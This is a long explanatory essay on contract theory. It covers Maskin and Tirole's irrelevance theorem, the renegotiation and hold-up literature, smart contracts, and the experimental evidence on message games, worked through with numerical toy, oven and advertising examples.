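Theorem 1 in Maskin and Tirole covers many more situations than toy designs. It concerns a complete contract that the parties would sign if they could describe every state. The theorem states that if this contract is Pareto-optimal and welfare-neutral, and two technical assumptions hold, a message game can give the parties the same payoffs in every state, even though they can't describe the states in advance.

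The first technical assumption is that the parties can describe in advance some fallback, such as not trading, that is always possible and that both like less than the contract's outcome. The second is that, under the contract, neither party ever pays or receives the most it could. Maskin and Tirole consider both assumptions mild. If the second narrowly fails, for instance because the best contract would take everything from a party that performs badly, a message game can still come as close to the result as the parties want.

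In the general version of the theorem, a challenger who proves the other side wrong chooses the outcome it likes best. That is enough to discourage lying, so the theorem doesn't need enormous fines.

The theorem also assumes that both parties learn the state when it occurs, start with the same beliefs about the odds, and can commit not to renegotiate. A court must be able to check afterwards whether an action was possible. Maskin and Tirole conjecture, but don't prove, that the theorem would still hold if the parties disagreed about the odds, or if each later learned something the other didn't.

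They also compare the message game with a demanding benchmark, a complete contract under which a court can check even the parties' payoffs. No real court could do that reliably, but the message game still matches the benchmark.

### When the colour of a widget matters

Welfare-neutrality is the condition that matters most. Two states are equivalent if, apart from the names of the things the parties can do, their preferences are the same in both. A strong year with an octopus and a crane is equivalent to a strong year with a robot and a kite if the payoffs are the same. Formally, there must be a one-to-one matching π of the actions in the two states θ and θ′, and constants αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ for each party i, such that

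uᵢ(x, y; θ) = αᵢ uᵢ(π(x), y; θ′) + βᵢ

for every action x and every division of money y. The constants allow for a state in which someone is better or worse off whatever happens, as long as this doesn't change what they would choose. A complete contract is welfare-neutral if it gives the parties the same payoffs in equivalent states, after adjusting for these constants.

The theorem needs this condition because a message game can reveal only facts that affect the parties' choices. In equivalent states the parties have the same options and preferences, so the game must lead to the same payoffs.

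Maskin and Tirole illustrate how this can fail with a worker who makes a widget for a customer. Working hard makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Hard work always produces a blue widget and shirking always produces a red one, though nobody cares about the colour.

If the parties could foresee the colours, the contract could pay the worker only for a blue widget. A hard worker would then always get paid, even if the widget turned out badly. If they couldn't foresee the colours, a court would later see a red widget but not know what red meant. The worker would say that red meant hard work, and the customer would say the opposite. Offering them a choice between a thing and a sum of money wouldn't show who was lying, because neither would pay anything for one colour over the other.

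The worker's pay would then have to depend on quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worker would work hard only for an extra 20, and that hard work raises the chance of high quality from 40 to 80 percent. Even a worker who didn't mind risk would need at least 50 more for a high-quality widget, because a 40-point increase in the chance of earning 50 is worth 20 on average. One hard worker in five would still miss out on that 50 through bad luck, so the customer would have to pay enough for workers who dislike risk to take the job. If courts can't check quality either, the contract must leave some chance that a low-quality widget goes unsold.

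Sometimes the parties can't get the worker to make any effort. In another example by Maskin and Tirole, a worker either works or shirks, and the parties then choose between two options. Each cell gives the employer's payoff first and the worker's second.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker worked | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Worker shirked | 0, 2 | 2, 5 |

A complete contract would prescribe option 2 after work and option 1 after shirking. The worker would get 4 by working and 2 by shirking, so she would work. But the two rows are equivalent states, because each person prefers option 2 by the same margin in both. If the parties can't describe the options in advance, the contract has to treat the rows alike. Prescribing option 2 in both would give the worker 4 for working and 5 for shirking, so she would shirk, and the employer would get 2 instead of 5.

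Insurance can fail for a similar reason. Maskin and Tirole imagine two people, one of whom will gain 3 by luck while the other loses 3. One action would cancel these shocks and another would double them. The two would like to agree to cancel the shocks whoever turns out to be lucky. But if they can't describe the actions, the contract can identify each action only by whom it favours, and that depends on who was lucky. The unlucky person prefers cancelling, while the lucky one would rather double the shocks. A contract that always chose the first person's favourite would therefore protect her when she was unlucky, but double her winnings at the other's expense when she was lucky.

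Two conditions rule out all these cases. The parties must have nothing to gain by insuring each other across equivalent states, and learning which of two equivalent states occurred must reveal nothing about how hard anyone worked. Maskin and Tirole prove that under these conditions, any complete contract has a welfare-neutral substitute that gives everyone the same expected payoffs. They report that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they knew of satisfied both conditions. But the standard model of an employee whose effort the employer can't observe violates the second, because pay depends on profit, which reveals something about effort but no longer affects what anyone wants once it has been earned.

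### Describing just one toy

The message game is still a lot of work for the studio, which has to list every toy it could make and give payoffs for all of them. Maskin and Tirole therefore added an opening round in which the studio proposes a single toy at a single price. If the company accepts, the game ends. If it refuses, it pays a small fee to a third party and the two play the full game.

In a strong year, the full game would give the company 15. If the fee is 1, refusing would leave it with 14, so it will accept any offer that gives it at least 14. The studio can therefore ask for up to 86 for the octopus, 1 more than the contract price, and this difference shrinks with the fee. The fee only serves to stop the company from refusing offers for no good reason. In equilibrium the parties describe one toy, and the rest of the procedure serves as a threat.

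This still requires the studio to be able to describe all the toys if it had to. If there were too many to describe, it could instead announce the payoff table, one toy, and that toy's number. For a small fee, the company could then ask which toy had some other number, or which number some other toy had, and challenge the answer. This version requires a stronger form of welfare-neutrality, because the parties may not be able to tell two states apart without describing infinitely many actions.

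### What the theorem means for the field

Maskin says the theorem doesn't make every contract as good as a complete one. The parties may still know things that a court can't check, and may be worse off because of it. In his example, each investment leads to a definite result. If luck also played a part, he notes, hidden effort would ordinarily keep the parties from reaching the ideal outcome, even if they could describe everything in advance. He claims only that being unable to describe the future doesn't add to that loss.

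Tirole concludes that rational parties never face truly unforeseen contingencies, though they may face ones they can't describe. He compares being unable to describe a contingency to lacking information. Suppose someone knows that next year will bring state A or state B, and that her income will be low in one of them, but doesn't know which. She could describe both states and still couldn't buy insurance against the bad one. Economists had spent decades studying how poor information limits contracts, so he doubts that indescribable contingencies require a new theory.

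He doesn't conclude that describing things in advance is useless. He writes that the theorem "may be more a challenge to modeling than a descriptive phenomenon", meaning that it may tell us more about how economists model incomplete contracts than about contracts themselves. He admits that he and his co-authors often developed their ideas with incomplete-contract models and only afterwards found complete-contract foundations for them.

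Maskin and Tirole proposed their games to find out what rational parties could achieve, not for everyday use. They argued that anyone who found the answer implausible should assume less rationality, but that economists had no satisfactory way to model this. Until they had one, researchers could go on assuming simple contracts, provided they remembered that this was an assumption.

That leaves open what counts as simple. Hart knew of no real contract with such a procedure, but Maskin and Tirole point to message games in university tenure reviews and regulatory hearings, and consider them simple enough. The comparison is limited because, although people make statements and others dispute them in a tenure review, nobody forfeits a large sum for a failed objection. In the game above, the fines give the parties their incentive to be honest.

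Researchers can also look for settings in which the best complete contract happens to be simple. In Tirole's example, an employer and an employee search for a new project. The employee is so averse to risk that he gets a fixed wage and cares mainly about which project they choose. Depending on how often the two would agree and how much effort the employee needs to make, the best complete contract may give the employer the final say, require both to consent, or let the employee choose after the employer has decided whether doing nothing is allowed. Tirole accepts that the results are this neat only in highly stylised models. He suspects that ownership and authority are also popular because people can apply what they learn about them in one setting to another, and because mistakes in using them do less harm.

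Tirole asks how a company could put odds on what a toy will be worth when it can't imagine the toy. He thinks people probably reason by analogy with earlier projects and adjust for what is different this time. But a company and a studio have worked on different projects, so their forecasts would often differ, and neither would know the other's. The theorem assumes that they share the same forecast. Maskin also concedes that forecasting payoffs at all may be too much to expect of people.

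Hart and Moore (1999) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, which assessed the criticisms and built a model meant to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. Maskin notes that a message game achieves nothing in their model, and that this result depends on the parties being unable to rule out renegotiation.

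## What changes if the parties can rewrite the contract?

The irrelevance theorem assumes that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, but Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that most private contracts don't prohibit it. If both parties want to replace their contract, usually nobody has a reason to stop them.

By renegotiating, the parties can avoid a bad outcome. Suppose the studio has promised the company a toy for 85. The toy is worth 100 to the company, but a cloth shortage has raised the cost of making it to 130. If they keep to the contract, the company gains 15 and the studio loses 45. If they cancel it and the studio pays the company 30, each is 15 better off.

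But some contracts work only because a bad outcome is possible. Under the accept-or-reject contract, for example, the company pays 100 for a toy worth 100 because refusing would get it nothing. If the toy costs 40 to make and the two can make a new deal after a refusal, they will split the gain of 60 by agreeing on a price of 70. The company would then end up with 30, so it refuses the original offer. The studio gets 30 instead of 60 and has less reason to look for a good toy.

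The message game fails in the same way. In the test with the wooden crane, a lying studio reveals its lie by making the crane rather than paying 30. But if it pays the 30, the challenge fails and the company owes 2,000 to an outsider. Both parties would rather cancel that fine and split the 2,000. So a lying studio pays 30 to gain 1,000, and a truthful challenge fails. The company foresees this and doesn't challenge, so the studio can lie safely.

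In *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail*, Watson (2003) excludes payments to outsiders from his model because, he argues, the parties would rewrite their instructions just before the court acted.

### When the parties know what they will trade

In their 1988 article *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Oliver Hart and John Moore worked out how renegotiation affects investment. In their model, the parties know from the start which good they will trade, but not what it will be worth or cost. A court can tell whether the good changed hands, but not who was to blame if it didn't.

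Suppose a bakery orders an oven built to an agreed drawing. The oven maker can first spend 35 on machinery that cuts the cost of building the oven by 40. A slump and a boom are equally likely.

| | Slump | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the bakery | 70 | 130 |
| Cost without the machinery | 60 | 100 |
| Cost with the machinery | 20 | 60 |

The oven is always worth building, and so is the machinery. Suppose the contract sets a price of 110. In a boom the bakery pays it, and the maker keeps the whole saving of 40. In a slump the bakery refuses to pay 110 for something worth 70. The two then renegotiate and split the gain, so the maker keeps only half the saving, or 20. On average the maker gains 30 from the machinery, less than its cost of 35. No other price does better, because a price low enough for the bakery in a slump is too low for the maker in a boom.

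The problem disappears if the court can also check whether the maker delivered the oven. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, made only this change to Hart and Moore's model and found that a simple option contract then leads to efficient investment and trade. The contract lets the seller decide whether to deliver, and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery.

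In the oven example, the contract could give the maker the right to deliver and collect 110. The maker would deliver in both kinds of year, because its cost never exceeds 100. It would therefore keep the full 40 and buy the machinery. The bakery would overpay in a slump and lose 10 on average, but the maker can compensate it when they sign. Neither could gain by proposing a new deal, because they already make the right trade. Nöldeke and Schmidt describe a class of cases like this one, in which the parties never need to renegotiate.

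Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey showed in 1994 that contract terms can sometimes shape later bargaining so that both sides invest efficiently. Economists call this renegotiation design. Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, points out that such results hold only if the parties know in advance which good they should trade and neither party's investment directly benefits the other.

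Option contracts don't always work when the parties can renegotiate. In *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, Edlin and Hermalin study an agent whose investment in an asset also makes the asset more valuable to the agent, which strengthens the agent's position if talks fail. When this effect outweighs hold-up, an option contract leads to the ideal investment. Otherwise the ideal is hard to reach, and often impossible.

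### Does it help if time runs out?

Watson objected that economists' standard method of modelling renegotiation, which he attributes to Maskin and Moore, was too crude because it treats the court as carrying out the trade. But usually one of the parties carries it out, sometimes only at the last moment.

In his example, a masonry company hires an advertising agency to prepare a campaign for a trade show. A good campaign is worth 5 to the company and 3 to the agency, which will gain clients from it. Suppose a good campaign costs the agency 6 in effort. The total gain is 8, so the effort is worthwhile, but an equal split gives the agency only 4.

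In *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, Serrano (2004) calculated how much of the 8 a contract could secure for the agency. If the parties can't renegotiate, it could be any amount from 0 to 8. If they can, and have equal bargaining power, the range under the standard method shrinks to between 3 and 4, so the agency makes no effort.

Watson solves this by letting the company choose, just before the show opens, whether to use the campaign for a price of, say, 4. Using it leaves the company with 1 and the agency with 7, which is enough to cover the agency's effort. If the company declines, the show opens before the parties can renegotiate and the campaign is worthless, so the company uses it.

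Serrano replied that the company can start arguing well before the show by announcing that it won't use the campaign at that price. If the agency gives in and they split the 8 equally, the company gets 4 instead of 1. If the agency also holds firm, they may both end up with nothing. Either side might back down, depending on what each expects of the other. The option is therefore certain to work only at a price of 1 or less, where the company has nothing to gain from holding out. At that price the agency gets 4, the same maximum as before.

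A deadline, then, helps only if both sides believe that nobody will reopen the terms before it arrives.

### One right toy among many

The parties are worse off if they don't know which good they will want. Ilya Segal studied this case in a 1999 article, *Complexity and Renegotiation*. In his model there are n possible trades, and only one will turn out to be efficient. He showed that as n grows, the outcome of every contract approaches the outcome with no contract.

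A version of the hold-up example with invented numbers shows why. The studio will again make a toy for the company. One toy, the hit, will be worth 100 to the company and cost 60 to make, or only 20 if the studio first spends 30 on tools. As in the original example, the tools raise the surplus from 40 to 80, but with no contract the studio gets only 20 of that gain. This is less than the tools cost, so it doesn't buy them.

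Now suppose the contract orders a particular toy, worth v to the company and costing c to make, for a price p. If that toy isn't the hit, the parties will renegotiate and make the hit instead. The studio could have insisted on the original order and earned p − c. It also gets half of what they gain by switching. If S is the surplus from the hit, the studio ends up with

p − c + ½(S − (v − c)) = ½S + p − ½(v + c)

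The last term is the midpoint between the value and the cost of the toy in the order. The studio gets half the surplus, as it would with no contract, plus the price minus that midpoint. So the contract improves the studio's incentive to invest only if investing lowers the midpoint.

If the parties know which toy will be the hit, they can simply order it for 80. The tools lower its midpoint from 80 to 60, so the agreed price of 80 adds 20 to the studio's return, and the studio gets the full 40.

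But if any of n toys could be the hit, an order for one of them has only a one in n chance of being for the hit. The tools don't affect the midpoint of any other toy, so the studio's return is 20 + 20/n.

| Number of possible toys | Studio's return on spending 30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 20 | 21 |
| 100 | 20.2 |
| No contract | 20 |

Letting one party choose the toy later doesn't fix this, because its choice won't depend on the tools. If the studio chooses, it will name a trinket that costs almost nothing to make, because the company will then pay it to make the hit instead. If the company chooses, it will ask for something gold-plated, and the studio will have to pay to get out of making it.

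More elaborate procedures don't solve the problem either. In an example with four toys, each of the three ordinary ones is worth exactly what it costs. The table shows each toy's midpoint in two possible situations.

| | Studio hasn't bought tools | Studio has bought tools |
|---|---|---|
| Toy A | 80 (the hit) | 75 |
| Toy B | 75 | 70 |
| Toy C | 70 | 65 |
| Toy D | 65 | 60 (the hit) |

The studio says it has bought tools and the company says it hasn't. The court can't tell who is lying, so the contract has to prescribe an outcome that gives neither of them a reason to lie. The contract can order any toy at any price, or no toy.

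Under any contract, the studio's payoff is at most 25 higher in the right-hand column than in the left. Half the rise in the surplus accounts for 20 of that, and no toy's midpoint differs between the columns by more than 5. If the contract rewarded the studio more than this for buying tools, the studio would also gain by pretending to have bought them. The contract can't punish both parties, because they always renegotiate to the hit and whatever it takes from one goes to the other.

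With more toys between 60 and 80, the steps get smaller. With 100 toys, each midpoint differs by only 0.2, so the studio's return is at most 20.2. In this example, no procedure can beat an order for a toy picked at random. The argument depends on the ordinary toys filling the range evenly and on every arrangement being equally likely.

Hart and Moore's 1999 reply to Maskin and Tirole used a similar model and reached a similar conclusion. If the company and the studio know in January that the hit will be a plush octopus, and can say so in a contract, they can order one at a fixed price and the studio will buy the tools. If they can foresee only that one toy out of many will have those payoffs, no contract helps much. This bears directly on the irrelevance theorem, because being unable to describe the toy leaves them worse off even though they forecast their payoffs equally well in both cases.

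Maskin and Tirole show that renegotiation makes welfare-neutrality, the condition their theorem relies on, harder to satisfy. In one of their examples, two situations differ only in what a wasteful option would give each party. If the parties must accept that option once it is chosen, a contract can use it as a threat to reveal which situation has occurred. If they will renegotiate it, no procedure can distinguish the two situations. Maskin and Tirole conclude that indescribability is more likely to matter when the parties can renegotiate.

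### Investments that help the other side

In the oven and tool examples, the seller invests to lower its own costs. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) studies investments that directly benefit the other party, such as a seller's work to improve quality. If the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, contracts do very little to encourage such investments.

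The midpoint formula shows why. In the example for Maskin's pricing rule, the studio could spend 30 on research that raised a toy's value from 60 to 100, with a production cost of 40. An order at a fixed price gives the studio no reason to do the research, since it would collect the same price and pay the same 40 whatever the toy was worth. In the formula, half the rise in the surplus is 20, but the midpoint also rises by 20, from 50 to 70, so the two cancel. With no contract, the studio would at least get a return of 20.

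So the order does harm. The studio would need the contract to fall back on something whose midpoint drops when the studio does research, and none of the available options does that. The best a contract can do is order no toy, which keeps the midpoint at zero and is the same as having no contract. Maskin's rule avoided this problem only because it relied on challenges, with a fine payable to an outsider.

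The result depends on its assumptions. In *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, Vercammen changed what the buyer and seller know about each other and found that contracts generally became valuable again. People also may not behave as the model predicts. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran a laboratory experiment with 490 participants and investments of this kind. Option contracts led to significantly more investment than no contract, even though the participants could renegotiate.

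Evans disputes the pessimistic results on theoretical grounds. In his contract, one party, say the company, names the toy and the price once both sides have invested, so the contract doesn't need to describe any toy in advance. The studio's option to accept those terms never expires. In some cases, one of the two parties must also deposit money as a guarantee of good behaviour.

Suppose the company names the right toy at the price both sides expected. The studio might make it at once, or it might hold out for a better deal, like an employee going on strike. Evans shows that both can be equilibria, because each is sensible if the two sides expect it. They can therefore expect the studio to make the toy at once if the company has invested properly and named fair terms, and to strike if it hasn't. The threat of a strike gives the company a reason to do both, and renegotiation doesn't remove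 that threat.

According to Evans, Segal, Hart and Moore, and Hausch and Che get a different answer because they assume, as economists usually do, that renegotiation has only one possible outcome. He cites evidence that people's bargaining depends on what others have done and spent. But his contract works only if both sides expect the same response to the same behaviour. Serrano treats multiple equilibria as a defect in Watson's option, since the parties could just as well end up in the bad one. Evans proves that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that two firms would reach it.

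### Fines decided by a coin toss

Maskin and Tirole have two replies to the problem of renegotiation. In one, they accept that the parties will renegotiate, and they change the fines in the message game.

In their solution, the company pays the fine for a failed challenge, and the studio receives it instead of an outsider, but in a form that hurts the company without benefiting the studio. This is possible if the company is risk-averse, meaning that it would pay something to avoid a fair gamble.

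Suppose that after a failed challenge, the two parties toss a coin for 10,000. If the studio doesn't mind risk, the toss is worth nothing to it, because it is equally likely to win or lose. It therefore has no reason to spoil a truthful challenge. In the test with the crane, the studio makes the crane, which exposes the lie.

The company dislikes risk. If it would pay 5 to avoid a toss for 100, then under a standard formula for risk aversion it would pay about 430 to avoid a toss for 1,000 and about 9,300 to avoid one for 10,000. If the studio dislikes risk too, the contract can raise the studio's winnings until the toss is worth zero to it, which makes the toss even worse for the company.

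The parties might want to renegotiate the toss. If the company's challenge is truthful, they have no need to, because the studio will make the crane without a coin toss. If the challenge is false, both can foresee the toss, and the company would pay the studio to call it off. With an equal split, it would pay about 4,650. It received 1,000 from the studio for making the challenge, so it ends up about 3,650 worse off and would have done better not to challenge.

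Maskin and Tirole prove in Theorem 3 that a message game can still achieve what the parties want, even if they can't describe the future and can't rule out renegotiation. The parties must be at least slightly risk-averse, there must be no limit on what they can pay each other, and the contract must satisfy the stricter version of welfare-neutrality. Maskin and Tirole say that suitable contracts exist even in Segal's model, which assumes that everyone is risk-neutral.

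Hart objected that the company could insure itself against the toss with someone who doesn't mind risk. Maskin and Tirole answered that the parties could keep the details of the randomising device, such as a computer program, secret. That is a reasonable answer if the insurer is an outside company, which would be unwise to cover a gamble whose odds it can't check. But a firm with thousands of small shareholders already spreads its risks, so it may hardly mind the toss even without insurance.

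The less the company minds risk, the more money the toss has to involve. If it would pay 5 to avoid a toss only when the toss is for 1,000, not 100, the stakes would have to exceed 20,000 to cancel out the 1,000 it gets for challenging. A small studio doesn't have 20,000 to lose. Maskin and Tirole suspect that small fines would be enough, as they are in their original theorem, but they don't prove it. Courts may also refuse to enforce the fines. Edlin and Hermalin mention this danger for some of their own contracts, whose terms a court might regard as punitive.

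Theorem 3 refutes the claim that renegotiation makes contracts useless for all rational parties, but it is much less convincing as an account of what a real company and studio could do.

### Can the parties lock the contract?

Maskin and Tirole also reply that rational parties shouldn't have to accept renegotiation. They ask why the parties can't write a clause that makes the contract irrevocable, as people do with irrevocable trusts.

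The usual answer is that a court gets involved only if someone sues, and neither party will sue if both have agreed to abandon the contract. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties could register the contract publicly and play the message game in front of an arbitrator. They note that labour negotiations already use similar arrangements.

The parties might leave the registered contract alone and sign a second one that undoes it. To stop this, the original contract can declare any second contract unenforceable and promise a large payment, say 1,000, to whichever party produces evidence of one. Suppose the company refuses the right toy, then offers the studio a new deal at 70. If the studio signs, it can take the document to the arbitrator and collect 1,000 from the company. The company could do the same to the studio, so neither dares to sign.

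Maskin and Tirole add that the threat makes a permanent arbitrator unnecessary. Someone has to step in only after one party produces evidence that the other has broken the rules.

Hart found a way around this too. The studio could sell the toy to a wholesaler for 69, and the wholesaler could sell it to the company for 71. The company and the studio sign nothing with each other, and each one's contract with the wholesaler is a first contract, so a ban on second contracts doesn't cover either sale.

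Maskin and Tirole reply that the original contract could also ban later trades with third parties. Such a ban would normally be wasteful, because most of those trades are legitimate. But the contract can limit the ban to cases where someone has departed from the expected course, for instance by refusing the right toy. If nobody does, the ban never takes effect and blocks no legitimate trades.

That works for parties who never make mistakes, but if the company refuses a good toy because of a misunderstanding, the studio can't sell it to anyone, and a toy worth 100 is wasted. The ban also has to reach wholesalers who never signed the contract and may not know about it. If they live in another country, someone there has to be willing to enforce the ban. Maskin and Tirole say that direct second contracts would be no problem with a single enforcement authority, and ask why enforcement isn't centralised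 in practice.

A contract that bars renegotiation also keeps the parties from cancelling it when that would be better for both, as it was for the company and the studio in the example of the cloth shortage. If they had foreseen that the cost might rise to 130, they could have provided for it in a table of payoffs, as Maskin and Tirole's parties do. If they hadn't, renegotiation was their only way to avoid a loss.

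Maskin and Tirole don't claim that real parties do any of this. They call renegotiation important and pervasive, but complain that economists have no theory of why rational people would allow it.

### Contracts in code

Two decades after Maskin and Tirole's article, Holden and Malani (2019) proposed in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* that blockchain might supply the missing commitment. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, which makes its entries what they call "very hard to reverse". A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms.

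An earlier version of the proposal, *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts*, takes its main example from a 1902 American court case. The Alaska Packers' Association had hired fishermen for the salmon season at agreed wages. Once they were in Alaska, they stopped work and demanded more. The company's manager couldn't find replacements, so he agreed. The court later blocked this renegotiation by refusing to enforce the higher wages, but that took a lawsuit, and the company couldn't have been sure of winning.

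Holden and Malani argue that a smart contract could help either by making the original contract impossible to renegotiate or by carrying out procedures that economists have designed, such as message games, whose fines the parties would otherwise cancel. The program could take deposits from both sides at the start and pay them out according to its rules, without a court. They also argue that if firms could trust contracts more, they would have less need to buy their suppliers, so firms would be smaller and output higher.

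Holden and Malani disclose that Malani advised a company that uses blockchain and that both had consulted for a start-up in the field. They say neither connection bears on their argument about changing contracts.

A program can hold the parties to what it controls, which is mainly the money in it. The company and the studio could still get around it by using Hart's wholesaler, or by leaving the program running and making a separate deal on paper or through another program. Maskin and Tirole's reward for informers could go into the code, but the program would have to detect the second contract. It could do so if both parties signed that contract with keys the program can check, but it can't determine whether an email or a sale through a wholesaler amounts to the same thing. These limits follow from Hart's objection, which long predates smart contracts.

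Enforcing the fines also becomes a problem again. A court can make a losing party sell its property to pay what it owes, but a program can take only what the party has deposited. For a fine of 2,000 to be credible, the company has to lock up 2,000 from the start, even though it expects never to pay. For a coin toss over 10,000, each side would have to lock up 10,000.

The two parties are still subject to the law after the program has run, so a judge who regards a payment as an unlawful penalty can order the recipient to return it. Holden and Malani note that courts already dislike some clauses that fix damages in advance, but they argue that judges may accept smart contracts between sophisticated parties who chose at the outset to be bound. The ledgers themselves can also be changed. In 2016, Ethereum's users altered theirs to undo the theft from an investment fund called the DAO.

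*Smart contracts and transaction costs* adds that people who use smart contracts often use pseudonyms. Ordinary traders who cheat risk their reputations, but a pseudonym is hard to connect with what its owner did elsewhere. So where the code has a gap, the parties may have less protection than under an ordinary contract.

The cloth shortage causes the most trouble under a contract of this kind. Suppose the program holds a deposit of 200 from the studio and pays it to the company if the toy doesn't arrive by Christmas. The studio would rather spend 130 to make a toy worth 100 than lose 200. The company would happily accept 30 to cancel the order, but if the program has no cancellation clause, it will still pay the company the deposit when the toy doesn't arrive. The company could promise to return the deposit after Christmas, but the program can't enforce that promise, so the studio would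 have to trust the company.

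## Do the mechanisms that replace foresight work when people play them?

Even if the company and the studio have ruled out renegotiation, perhaps by putting their contract into a program that neither can stop, the message game still depends on what each knows about the other's knowledge. When the studio lies, the company has to be sure that it is a lie, and the studio has to be sure that the company knows. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Maskin and Tirole assume that the state is common knowledge once it has occurred, but two people who inspect the same goods can form slightly different impressions.

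### A small doubt about quality

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, asked what happens when the parties are almost certain about the state. They use a short message game borrowed from Hart and Moore, in which a buyer and a seller trade one item that costs nothing to make. The item is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and a court can't tell which. The parties want the buyer to pay the full value either way, which would give the seller the whole benefit of any improvement.

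The buyer announces the quality and pays 14 for "high" or 10 for "low". If the seller challenges a "low", the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the item for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller collects the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

This works when both know the quality for certain. A buyer who lied about a high-quality item would take it at 6, because a gain of 8 is better than a 50% chance of something worth 14. The challenge earns the seller 15 instead of 10, and the liar ends up with −1 instead of 0. An honest buyer would refuse, because a gain of 4 is worse than a 50% chance of something worth 10, so the seller would lose money by challenging him.

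Now suppose that high and low quality are equally likely and that each side has only an impression of the quality. The seller's impression is wrong about once in 100 deals and the buyer's about once in 10,000. The seller sees high quality, but the buyer announces "low". If she believes that buyers tell the truth, one of them has made a mistake, and it is about 100 times more likely to be her. A challenge would probably fail, so she doesn't make one. The buyer can work this out, so when he sees high quality he announces "low" and pays 10 for an item worth 14.

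The seller's trust in the buyer's honesty therefore lets the buyer lie safely. Aghion and colleagues prove that in this example no equilibrium approaches full honesty as the errors shrink towards zero, even if the parties can randomise.

A different pattern of errors has a worse effect. Suppose the buyer and seller judge quality equally accurately, and when they disagree the quality is usually low. The game then has an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges, because the buyer would take a challenge as a sign that she had seen low quality and would refuse to pay 6. A buyer who was certain of the quality, and certain that the seller was too, would learn nothing about it from a challenge. In this equilibrium the item sells for 10 whatever its quality, so the seller has no reason to improve it.

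Aghion and colleagues extend this to every message game with finitely many states and moves. If the parties want a rule that fails a condition called Maskin monotonicity, some arbitrarily small errors create an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. The condition requires that if a rule picks an outcome in one state, and nobody ranks that outcome lower in a second state, the rule picks it there too. If a rule sets a price of 10 for a low-quality item, for example, the buyer is at least as willing to pay 10 for a good one, and the seller likes 10 equally in both states, so a monotonic rule must set the same price for both. A contract that pays the seller more for quality that only the buyer values therefore fails the condition, and preventing hold-up requires such contracts.

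The theorem establishes only that some small errors do this damage. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only errors that fit this. This restriction would exclude the example in which both sides are equally accurate, but it would not obviously exclude the earlier one, where the buyer's impression of what the item is worth to him is a hundred times more reliable than the seller's. A recent survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), still treats the 2012 theorem as the main negative result on games with several stages.

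The theorem also restores some of the importance of ownership. Aghion and colleagues study a seller who can invest in quality that only the buyer will later observe. If the seller owns the item and can earn something from it when the buyer refuses to trade, a contract can bring investment close to the efficient level. No contract does as well if the seller lacks that outside option.

### Private information and the irrelevance theorem

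The buyer and seller in this example could describe both states in advance but can't prove which one occurred, so the 2012 result doesn't show that being unable to describe the future causes a loss of its own.

Kunimoto's *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage* (2008) showed that indescribability can matter if the parties have different information both when they sign and when they trade. In 2010 he proved that it doesn't matter if they have the same information when they sign and learn different things only later, which is close to what Maskin and Tirole had conjectured. If the studio finds out in November that its costs have risen and the company doesn't, the irrelevance theorem can still hold, but if the studio already had private information about its prospects in January, the theorem may fail.

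### Why honest people expected a challenge

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had 348 undergraduates play a game of this kind at the University of Melbourne in 2009, and recruited another 340 people for follow-up sessions. They published the results in 2018 in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*.

Each participant was a buyer or a seller for 20 rounds and never had the same partner twice in the same half of the session. The buyer received a container that was equally likely to be worth 70 or 20 to him. Buyer and seller each saw a ball drawn from it. In ten of the rounds, the ball's colour revealed the value for certain. In the other ten, it indicated the wrong value 5 percent of the time in some sessions and 10 percent in others.

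The buyer announced a "high" or "low" value and paid half of it, 35 or 10. If the seller challenged, the buyer lost 25 and received a counter-offer of 75 after a "high" announcement or 25 after a "low" one. If the buyer accepted, the seller got the counter-offer price and the 25 the buyer had lost. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller also lost 25.

Without errors, the later stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4 percent of lies and fewer than 5 percent of truthful announcements. Buyers nearly always accepted the counter-offer after lying and refused it after telling the truth. Yet buyers with a high signal lied 30.8 percent of the time, and about a quarter were still lying in the last four rounds.

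To find out why, the experimenters ran longer sessions with 90 people and paid them for accurate predictions. The average buyer thought a truthful "high" had a 30.4 percent chance of being challenged, but the actual rate was 9.1 percent. He thought a lie had a 58.7 percent chance of being challenged, but the actual rate was 85.0 percent. When his container is worth 70, a buyer who lies earns 60 if the seller doesn't challenge him and 20 if she does. A buyer who tells the truth earns 35 if he isn't challenged and loses 25 if he is.

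| | Buyer tells the truth | Buyer lies |
|---|---|---|
| If sellers did what buyers expected | 17 | 37 |
| What sellers actually did | 30 | 26 |

Honesty earned buyers slightly more than lying, but the average buyer had reason to expect it to earn much less. Even when buyers told the truth, their stated beliefs implied in 72.7 percent of cases that lying would earn more. These truthful buyers seem to have been honest because they preferred to be, with little influence from the fines.

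Experience didn't correct the mistake for everyone. A buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers treat honest buyers, and about a quarter of the buyers in the longer sessions lied in each of the last ten rounds. These buyers told nearly two thirds of all the lies.

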